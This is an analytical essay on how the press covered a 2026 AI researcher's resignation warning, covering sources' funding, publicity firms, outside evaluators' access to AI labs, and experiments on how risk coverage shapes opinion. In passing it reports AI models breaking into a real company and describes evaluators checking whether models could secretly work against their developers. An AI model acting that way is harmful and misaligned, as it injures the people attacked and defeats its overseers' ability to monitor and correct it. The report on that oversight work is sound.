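Some critics used Coxon's earlier life to suggest that he had gone into the industry as a campaigner. Sacks suggested that he might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave, pointing to his fellowship at Newspeak House, a London residential college for people interested in technology and politics, and a 2022 scholarship from a charity that funds AI safety work. Amuse on X, although sympathetic to Sacks, did not treat this background as proof. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) made a similar argument to Sacks's in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*,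 describing Coxon as a long-time believer in AI doom who had entered the big companies and then chosen his moment, though he thought the belief "seems heartfelt".

The *Journal*'s profile supports only part of this. Coxon had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on the danger, while still at school. But a former colleague at OpenAI remembered a "normal researcher", and a friend had once tried and failed to talk him out of working on pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world. A planted campaigner would have had good reason to agree with the friend, or at least to move to a safety team. The early reading does undermine the popular story that a programmer suddenly took fright at his own work, since Coxon was already worried when he started and what he saw there made the worry urgent.

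### "Not at all"

Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics in Silicon Valley, raised the most specific doubt about Coxon's honesty. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, two people familiar with the matter told Pirate Wires that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon, and the publication had seen an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. On the same day, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he replied, "Not at all." Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

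Coxon made a narrower claim to the *Washington Post*, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). He said he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, but had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. An email from the following day does not contradict this. RedState also relays a claim that the firm had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to run alongside Coxon's. If so, somebody had told the firm when the announcement was coming, though not necessarily Coxon.

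Coxon's answer to Baier is harder to defend, even if Pirate Wires' anonymous sources are set aside. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, has said openly that he advised Coxon before the resignation. The *Journal* reported in its profile that Coxon decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. He may have taken "work with" to mean a formal arrangement, but on an ordinary reading of the question, his answer of "Not at all" was untrue.

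This affects how far to trust Coxon where his word is the only evidence, but not Hubinger's account of Anthropic's alignment work or the record of the summer's break-ins. Asianet Newsable notes that Pirate Wires did not challenge the risk claims.

RedState and Asianet Newsable also listed the firm's clients differently, though both drew on the same Pirate Wires report. RedState named several liberal foundations and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Asianet Newsable also included Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of extinction talk. A firm that has represented both Yudkowsky and Gebru sells publicity to people with opposing views of AI.

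Amuse on X found other signs of coordination. Three advocates of AI regulation, including Kokotajlo, reposted the thread with comments within 15 minutes. The group chat may explain the speed. Some of their organisations also share a funder who was an early investor in Anthropic, though Amuse on X concedes that no document shows the funder directing a post.

Organised help can get a post started but cannot easily explain 170 million views. Jan Leike, a far more senior researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint, and Fortune (2026) reports that his post drew about 6 million. Many of the same advocates were active then. By September 2026, AI models had broken into a real company, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a slowdown, and a bill to ban superintelligence was public. These developments explain the difference better than a publicity firm does, though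 nobody outside X can see how its software ranked the posts. Elon Musk, who owns X and could have checked, said he could not recall such a reception for a nearly inactive new account.

### Fear as a sales pitch

The Associated Press' first story included the sceptics' view that companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. In this view, investors who hear that a product could end civilisation may conclude that it is worth a great deal, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Lawmakers who hear the same thing may pass rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers cannot. Amuse on X quotes Sacks saying that "the ultimate target is open source", because strict rules might require developers to monitor or recall their models, which they cannot do with freely downloadable ones.

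Amodei did not dispute Coxon's warning, and paddo quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Four days after the resignation, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, and regulating developers who would not join voluntarily. He also discussed a government waiver from competition law. Coxon's warning made that proposal more timely, and his praise of Anthropic did not hurt the company.

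Other facts are hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings were meant to raise the share price. An executive with that aim would be unlikely to announce, shortly before a share sale, that the company lacked a plan for its central safety problem. L'ADN notes that companies about to list their shares are supposed to be extremely careful about what they say. Coxon gave up his Anthropic stock, so he was accurate in saying that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he kept his OpenAI stock, which leaves him with a financial interest in the industry.

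Coxon's account also contradicts the marketing theory. Companies that exaggerated the danger to impress investors would sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon says they sound calmer in public, and Marks says concern rises with seniority. Internal messages would show who is right, if a court or regulator ever published them.

By late September even hostile commentators mostly accepted that the researchers meant what they said. Amuse on X wrote that sincerity "is not the test" and asked what the researchers would do with the power they wanted. That is the better question, because a sincere belief can also suit an employer. Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and because they fear less responsible competitors. An employee who believes AI might kill everyone has to face the possibility that the work is terrible, but the further belief that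 a careful company must therefore stay in front gives them a comfortable reason to keep a salaried job. Coxon and Amodei share the first belief and disagree about the second, so the second most needs outside scrutiny, but reporters gave most of their attention to the first.

Coxon's critics have interests too. Sacks is an investor, and L'ADN notes that he ran AI and cryptocurrency policy for the Trump administration until March, so he was partly defending his own approach. Jensen Huang praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. He runs Nvidia, whose chip sales a slowdown would hurt. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build general AI.

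The AI industry has also paid for messaging. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, Build American AI, the sister organisation of an industry-funded political committee, offered influencers money to present Chinese AI as a threat. It approached Lorenz, who exposed the scheme in WIRED. She and Tyler Johnston, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, later connected the organisation to two X accounts, one mocking "doomers" and one posing as a violent doomer. Obsolete's writer was promoting a book on the subject, and the article gives no evidence that anyone paid Coxon's critics. Lorenz's own record shows that some of them were not friendly to the industry.

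### Leaving and staying

Coxon was one of several insiders who left AI companies that year. A safety researcher had left Anthropic earlier in the year to study poetry, warning that "the world is in peril". Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for the evaluator METR and later wrote that "we may not survive this". By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture broken. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson got less attention than Coxon, but reporters may have more to learn from him because he knows how a company writes the documents their stories depend on.

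In his thread, Coxon called on other researchers to rethink their work, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Yoshua Bengio went further on 8 October with an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

If many people took that advice, reporters would have more former staff to call, and some would join evaluators or universities, where independent expertise is scarce. But the companies would lose people like Hubinger and Marks, whose confirmation carried weight because they still worked there. The remaining staff would on average be less worried, so their public statements would sound more reassuring even if the models were no safer. A reporter comparing statements from 2026 and 2028 could easily mistake this change in staff for a drop in risk.

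### Whether the quarrel let anyone else in

Within days of the resignation, powerful people were disagreeing in public. Asianet Newsable lists Amodei, Altman and Musk as favouring pacing development, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang as opposing broad slowdowns. President Trump rejected the warnings and said that "whoever wins AI wins". Bennett's indexing theory predicts that outside critics would have gained news coverage as this dispute grew.

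In the earliest coverage, the *Journal*'s exclusive, the Associated Press' first report and Axios' interview together quoted five named people: Coxon, Altman, Pachocki, Sanders and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. None was an AI researcher independent of the companies. The Associated Press at first attributed the marketing argument to unnamed "skeptics", but by 27 September it was quoting critics by name, including Harrison Rolfes and Sarah Shoker.

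That is the direction indexing predicts, but a handful of stories cannot establish it, and the order of events does not fit it neatly. Fortune quoted Lorenz's criticism on 10 September, two days before the All-In episode that did most to turn the argument into a quarrel among the powerful. Reporters also call more people when they have more time, whether or not there is a dispute. A proper test would compare who was quoted in July, when industry leaders were signing the same statement, with who was quoted in mid-September. No published study appears to have sampled the September coverage.

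The disagreement also drew in mostly investors, chief executives and politicians, who already had power. Most of them argued within Coxon's framing. L'ADN gives the All-In episode's title as "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?", which offers two answers to a single question. Sacks had some success in shifting the question to who had arranged the publicity, and two weeks later Pirate Wires was reporting on an email from a communications firm. Bode wanted journalists to write about corruption, weakened regulators and the climate, but he had to devote much of his own article to Coxon.

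## Money, access and publicity behind the sources

The dispute over Coxon's resignation soon turned to money. His critics pointed to the donors behind the groups that spread his warning, and to the publicity firm that reportedly worked with him. Grant lists, contracts and company statements can show who received what and on which terms, but not that a payment changed what anyone said. Donors mostly choose people who already agree with them, so a campaigner's opinion may be the same before and after the money arrives. The money can still matter, because it frees that campaigner to answer reporters' calls all day while someone with the opposite opinion is at work.

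Several donors to AI safety groups publish their grants, and American charities file public tax returns. AI companies do not publish what they spend on publicity or which reporters they brief. Anyone looking for payments will therefore find more about the safety movement than about the companies, though the companies have far more to spend.

### What the companies offer newsrooms

An early interview is one of the easiest information subsidies for a company to provide. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that in May 2025 TIME published an article about Claude 4 Opus before Anthropic had announced the model, then briefly withdrew it, apparently because of a time zone mix-up. The article carried both Anthropic's warning that the model might help novices build biological weapons and its reassurance that it had applied stronger protections. Jared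 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to synthesise a virus like the one that causes COVID.

Obsolete got a different story out of the same launch by comparing old and new versions of Anthropic's safety policy. Both were public, so a reporter needed no invitation to write the story. In 2023 the company had promised to define its fourth level of risk by the time it reached the third. Claude 4 Opus reached the third, and Obsolete reported that the fourth still had no public definition. Anthropic replied after publication that its policy did set capability thresholds for that level. Obsolete added the reply but pointed out that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the new policy did not spell out.

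Many newsrooms also do business with the companies they cover. The Objective gives the example of the Associated Press, which announced rules for its journalists' use of ChatGPT alongside its agreement to license material to OpenAI. In May 2024 News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI that the *Journal* reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. The *Journal*'s stories about OpenAI have carried a line disclosing the deal. The *New York Times* has the opposite interest, since it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over their use of its articles.

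Despite its licence, the *Journal* published Coxon's charge that OpenAI was acting irresponsibly. That is some evidence against crude influence, though one prominent story is a weak test. The influence of a commercial tie would be harder to spot in routine coverage, because readers cannot see which questions a reporter decided not to ask.

Companies also pay for newsroom technology. Microsoft partners with the Online News Association on a programme on AI in journalism. The Lenfest Institute, a non-profit that owns the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, runs its AI fellowships with OpenAI and Microsoft. Through that programme the San Francisco Standard received $150,000, partly to build a news app that uses AI, according to Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going 'AI-native'*. The grant requires the Standard to share what it learns with other news organisations. Jim Friedlich, who runs the institute,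 said newsrooms should offer such services themselves so that readers don't rely purely on chatbots.

None of this buys coverage of frontier risk, and Friedlich's argument is reasonable. But the Standard covers the city where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, and it now has a product that will do better if people trust AI. It could disclose that interest in one sentence in its stories about either company.

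The industry also spends on politics. Leading the Future, the political committee whose sister organisation had offered to pay influencers, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI says it is not responsible for the committee. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation. A reporter who quotes either group on whether frontier AI is dangerous is quoting an organisation backed by AI industry money.

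### Who pays the campaigners

The newsletter Amuse on X made the most specific accusation about Coxon's supporters. Its author, Alexander Muse, listed grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, gives money to groups working on AI risk. Muse correctly copied the sums from the fund's published list. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives these totals for organisations that reporters quote or that train reporters.

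| Organisation | Total recommended in 2025 | Part that is a matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo | $2,035,000 | $500,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | none |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 |
| Center for AI Safety and its campaigning arm | $1,061,000 | none |
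| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | $200,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $428,000 |
| Encode | $516,000 | none |

A matching pledge pays out only if other donors also give, so about $3.4 million of the $9.3 million in the table was conditional. Only $215,000 of MIRI's total was unconditional. Muse did not mention this condition, which applied to a quarter of the AI Futures Project's money. One of the three advocates he names, Peter Wildeford, works for the AI Policy Network, but the grant Muse lists went to the AI Policy Institute. Muse does not explain how the two organizations are connected.

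The fund's list also shows how small this field is. Tallinn asks a panel of "recommenders" to judge the applications. The 2025 panel included Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, although he was not on the track that recommended nearly all of MIRI's money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who vouched for METR's judgement on Anthropic's research speed in November 2026, was a recommender on the track that supplied the largest share of METR's award. Mowshowitz was not paid for praising METR, and he may have backed it because he thinks its work is good. A reporter looking for an independent opinion of METR should still know about his role in the award.

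Muse makes a sharper point about the source of the donors' wealth, concluding that the groups presented as independent grew out of "the same financial soil" as Anthropic, the company they warn about. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, also took part. Shapira (2026), one of the fund's recommenders, writes in *Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* that Tallinn is among Anthropic's largest shareholders.

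A donor's stake in an AI company is a real financial interest, but regulation could raise or lower its value. If a donor owned a thousandth of a company worth $2 trillion, the holding would be worth $2 billion. A law that cut the company's value by 2% would cost the donor $40 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all its grantees in 2025. A law that kept out smaller rivals and raised the value by 2% would earn the donor the same amount. Licensing rules might have that effect. A ban on superintelligence, which MIRI's leaders favour, would almost certainly lower the company's value, so funding that campaign would be a poor way to protect an Anthropic holding.

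A more plausible worry is that safety groups depend on donors whose wealth may be tied to AI companies. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that the next wave of such money depends on AI companies selling shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied up in AI, and asks what would happen to safety funding if the companies lost 80% of their value. Groups that depend on these donors need not soften their claims to please them, but their budgets would shrink if AI companies lost much of their value, an outcome many of these groups campaign for.

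Companies and safety donors sometimes contribute to the same fund. The AI Safety Fund, set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million, supports research and independent evaluations. Its money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropists including Tallinn, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund's grantees therefore can't be neatly classified as funded by either the industry or its critics.

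### Reporters whose salaries come from donors

Some of the same donors pay for journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of fellows it places in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, TIME, the *Guardian* and NBC News. It has received about $26 million since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants. Open Philanthropy's page for an early $575,000 grant lists the fellowship under its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". That purpose differs from supporting good reporting in general, though the two can overlap.

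The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 16 fellows of 2025 and found AI safety and regulation among their most frequent topics. Many of the conservative outlet's examples don't fit its headline well, because they concern eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating at school and data centres' energy use, which are common topics in AI coverage everywhere and have little to do with extinction. The review also didn't compare the fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters at the same newsrooms, so it can't show whether the fellowship changed the mix of stories.

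The Examiner's better evidence is about staffing. NBC News announced large layoffs about a month after it took on its Tarbell fellow, whose salary came from outside. An editor who is cutting reporters will find it much easier to keep one the newsroom doesn't have to pay. A donor can therefore increase coverage of a subject without speaking to an editor.

In October 2026, Tani (2026) first reported, in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, that the Tarbell Center would spend that sum by the end of 2027, and described the Center as close to the AI safety movement. Its grants over the previous four years had totaled about $400,000. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, the first new grant is $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR also gets $250,000 for its "Power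 and Influence" desk. Creative Writing News names Newton among the journalists who judge Tarbell's applications for reporting grants.

Cillian Crosson, the Center's director, says firewalls separate the Center from its donors and the newsrooms from the Center. The Center names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. NBC did so when its fellow wrote about OpenAI's legal tactics against critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which had given money to the Center. Roose said the Center had not interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer. Brett Neely, who runs the NPR desk that received the $250,000, was asked about the grant on air in NPR's *For reporters covering AI*. He said that funders "don't tell us what to do" and do not see the work in advance.

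These safeguards deal with instructions but do less about selection, because Tarbell still decides which newsrooms and projects get money, and its priorities include reporting on frontier companies and their political influence. The effect at NPR would be hard to measure because Neely's team had already sped up its AI coverage in September, before the public heard of the grant, in response to listener demand.

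Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research and is a source for Tarbell's fellows, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell through Manifund in 2025. He wrote that its reporters had read his papers, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he had dealt with, and he stressed that he did not mean they shared his opinions. His praise is useful because he is able to judge their competence, but he is also a source funding the people who quote him. The Tarbell Center returned the donation in September 2026 for an unrelated reason, along with the rest of the $28,650 it had raised on Manifund's site, in protest at someone Manifund had hired.

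### What the evaluators may see and say

Hobbhahn's organisation is one of several that now work inside the companies. Of the two main arrangements, Anthropic's agreement with METR gives more access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, since October, six METR staff have had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, though it says it tries to share such details when the stakes justify it.

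Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company explaining that it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and that METR may then say whether it thinks each redaction was justified. Reporters can ask about any redaction METR objects to publicly, as it did in November when it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of its most informative evidence.

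Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. Outsiders can check little in this field, so a reporter who treats the published review as an independent verdict could be badly misled. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

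Anthropic also requires that its evaluators own no stake in the company and do not depend on it for money. METR can satisfy that rule while accepting grants from Tallinn, who owns a stake. The sums are small and METR has published findings that Anthropic would not have chosen, so the grants give little reason to suspect it. A stricter rule would also cover an evaluator's donors.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than its chief executive had promised. In September Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a separate task for each. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of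 reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold material for security, intellectual property or practical reasons, but has agreed not to hide anything merely because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, and Apollo can then explain how the removal weakens its conclusions.

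The rules on talking to staff are tighter. Apollo may interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish an approved employee's claim, such as that managers ignored a warning, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal, but readers would not learn what the claim was. An engineer with a serious worry might reasonably prefer to go to a newspaper.

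Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in an NPR story that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not yet on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary programme but said it did not meet Altman's pledge.

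Four months is a large improvement on the two days that METR and Redwood were first offered after the Hugging Face break-in, and on the short periods that evaluators had complained about to NPR in the autumn. But the companies still choose who evaluates them, and no contract can remove the incentive for an organisation that hopes for a second invitation to be polite in its first report.

### Advice on talking to reporters

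Safety advocates also advise one another on how to deal with the press. *Why Talk to Journalists*, an AI journalist's post on a forum for effective altruists, whose movement gives much of its money to preventing AI catastrophe, urges people in AI safety to answer reporters' calls. The journalist argues that if they refuse, corporate publicists and people like David Sacks will supply the quotations. The post advises potential whistleblowers on staff to practise on low-stakes conversations, so that they already know a journalist when the time comes. It recommends experienced beat reporters over junior ones, and tells sources that they can do all this while saying only true things.

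"It's pretty easy to steer articles," the author writes, because one quotation can connect a story to existential risk when the journalist would not have made the link. The example is a CNN report on a suicide involving ChatGPT, in which an anonymous former OpenAI employee said that the leading companies were all rushing to release products. This example doesn't fully support the claim, because a critic with no fear of extinction could have made the same point about commercial haste, and the post offers no evidence that readers connected it to existential risk.

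Company publicists presumably give similar advice, but they seldom post it publicly. The advocates deserve credit for their openness, and encouraging knowledgeable people to talk is good for journalism. Still, the word "steer" should make reporters wary, because a source who follows this advice has already chosen how to frame the story. One reader of the post objected that it was "Machiavellian" and that most people speak up out of concern for others. The author conceded that journalists tend to be cynical and agreed that some sources act altruistically.

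## What coverage does to readers and lawmakers: experiments and polls

Sources who try to steer an article assume that coverage changes minds, and so do critics of frontier AI reporting. These critics allege that stories about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and sexual deepfakes. They also allege that a narrow set of sources limits the policies people consider, so that readers who hear mostly from company leaders think only of the remedies those leaders propose.

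To support the charge of crowding out, researchers would have to show that people who read about extinction then care less about present harms than similar people who did not. Even that finding would apply only to readers. Editors, legislators and donors have limited time and money, so they could neglect a problem that the public still worries about.

Testing the charge of narrowing would take a different experiment. Participants would read versions of the same story that quote different people, then say without prompting what should be done. If those whose version quoted only company staff named fewer remedies, the critics would have a good case. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, although some studies come close to parts of it.

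### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

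Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi give no figure for that study.

| Rating | Study 1, February 2024 | Study 2, May 2024 | Study 3, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
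| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had listed 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, three or four would pass the usual statistical test by chance, so the table marks a result as significant only if it remained significant after an adjustment for the number of tests.

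The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. If they also distracted people from present harms, the last three rows should show clear falls, but only one does, a fall of 0.42 points out of ten. It narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual cut-off of 0.05, which is a poor reason to ignore it. A better reason is that Study 3 put the question to more people and found a small rise. Its published p-value implies a 95% range from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. A simple average of the two studies is still a fall of about 0.15 points. Extinction stories may therefore make present harms seem very slightly less serious, but the data fit no effect just as well.

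Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and rated present harms as more likely. They expected the two to have about the same impact.

The experiments cannot settle the wider dispute, partly because participants could rate both extinction and deepfakes as serious risks, whereas editors have limited space to cover them. Participants also read a few headlines once and answered immediately, while the critics are concerned about months of coverage. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

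*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, also interprets the result as evidence against the idea that individual readers get distracted, while leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

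The policy record from 2023 doesn't clearly support either side. Five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous models. The Bletchley summit opened two days later, and three of its four round tables on risk were about frontier dangers.

### Whole articles, but no comparison group

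The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform the public about extinction risks, tested whole articles and videos, which are closer to how people usually encounter warnings than five headlines alone. In April 2023 it recruited 350 Americans, 50 for each of seven news items. Participants named three events that might cause human extinction in the next century, read or watched their item, and then answered again. The group posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum.

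Of those who read an article from *The Economist*, 52% gave AI more prominence in their second answers than in their first. The figure was 48% for items from CNBC and CNN and for an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time*, and about 30% for two Fox News items. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

These rises are larger than those Hoes and Gilardi measured, but they are weaker evidence. The Observatory describes no control group, and people asked to name causes of extinction just after reading an article about AI causing it can easily guess what the researchers hope to hear. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard book talk, has the same weakness, and its audience had chosen to come.

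The Observatory suggested that outlets people trust have more effect, since more than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time* to some degree, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But each outlet supplied a different article, so differences in effect could equally come from the articles themselves. The samples were also small. With 50 people per item, the difference between 52% and 48% is two people. *Time* also published the item that raised readers' average estimate of the chance of extinction the least, an essay co-written by the Observatory's director. It raised the estimate by about four percentage points, compared with 11 for Yudkowsky's essay in the same magazine.

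The share of participants who mentioned AI before seeing any item rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. This is an increase of 78%, not the 178% the Observatory reports.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

To separate the effect of a source from the effect of its message, researchers must attribute the same text to different sources. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did this with 2,142 Americans, though they tested views of AI's environmental effects, not frontier risk. Four groups read a short text that presented AI as either saving or consuming energy and was attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. A fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment on a scale from −100 to 100.

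In an experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the content of a text affected scores far more than its source did. The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the score by about 20 points, and the negative text lowered it by about 29 (28.4 when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from the news). The source mattered for only one of the outcomes measured, the appeal of a refrigerator with AI features. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment on home heating in which the messenger's knowledge and trustworthiness made no difference.

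This seems to contradict Becker's hierarchy of credibility, the idea that people believe those with higher standing. But the contrast between the speakers was mild. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so readers could see a scientist behind both versions. Neither speaker was a company selling a product or a campaigner promoting a cause.

Zhang's *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the question. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post about an AI risk on the social network Weibo. The post named its source as scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Zhang measured how credible people found the post, how much they feared AI, and their trust in AI and in science before and after. The published record includes the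 data and the design but no findings. Only about 106 people saw each kind of source, enough to detect a moderate difference between companies and scientists but not a small one. The experiment did not include campaigners as a source or ask about remedies.

When asked directly, people favor some sources over others. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict regulation, found that Americans looked to university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. People who knew least about AI were more likely to rely on AI companies. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Americans see AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, although opinions of AI scientists divide less along party lines.

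People who say they distrust companies may still absorb a company's account from an ordinary news story. If further experiments confirm that the message influences readers much more than its source does, then reporters' reliance on a few sources matters mainly because it determines which messages get printed. A company could then define a problem even for readers who distrust it, as long as reporters passed on its description.

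Brodeur and colleagues also came close to testing whether coverage narrows the policies readers consider. The negative text raised support for regulating AI companies by 5.4 points. The positive text raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, perhaps because it was about energy-efficient buildings, which the subsidy would fund. Each text raised support for a policy that matched it, but the survey named the policies, so it cannot show whether readers would have thought of others.

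The negative text was only about energy, yet it lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Bad news about one harm from AI therefore seems more likely to increase worry about other harms than to crowd it out.

### Why campaigners doubt the extinction message

Some campaigners who take extinction seriously think that talking about it wins little public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for the Seismic Foundation and other organisations that want stronger AI policy, argue that years of warnings from famous people have produced no mass movement. They offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about death; they underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid self-improvement feel unreal; and they engage most with dangers they can connect to their own lives, which is hard to do with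 a machine takeover.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an obvious counterexample because it affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three mechanisms applies to AI.

Their main new evidence is a message test on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

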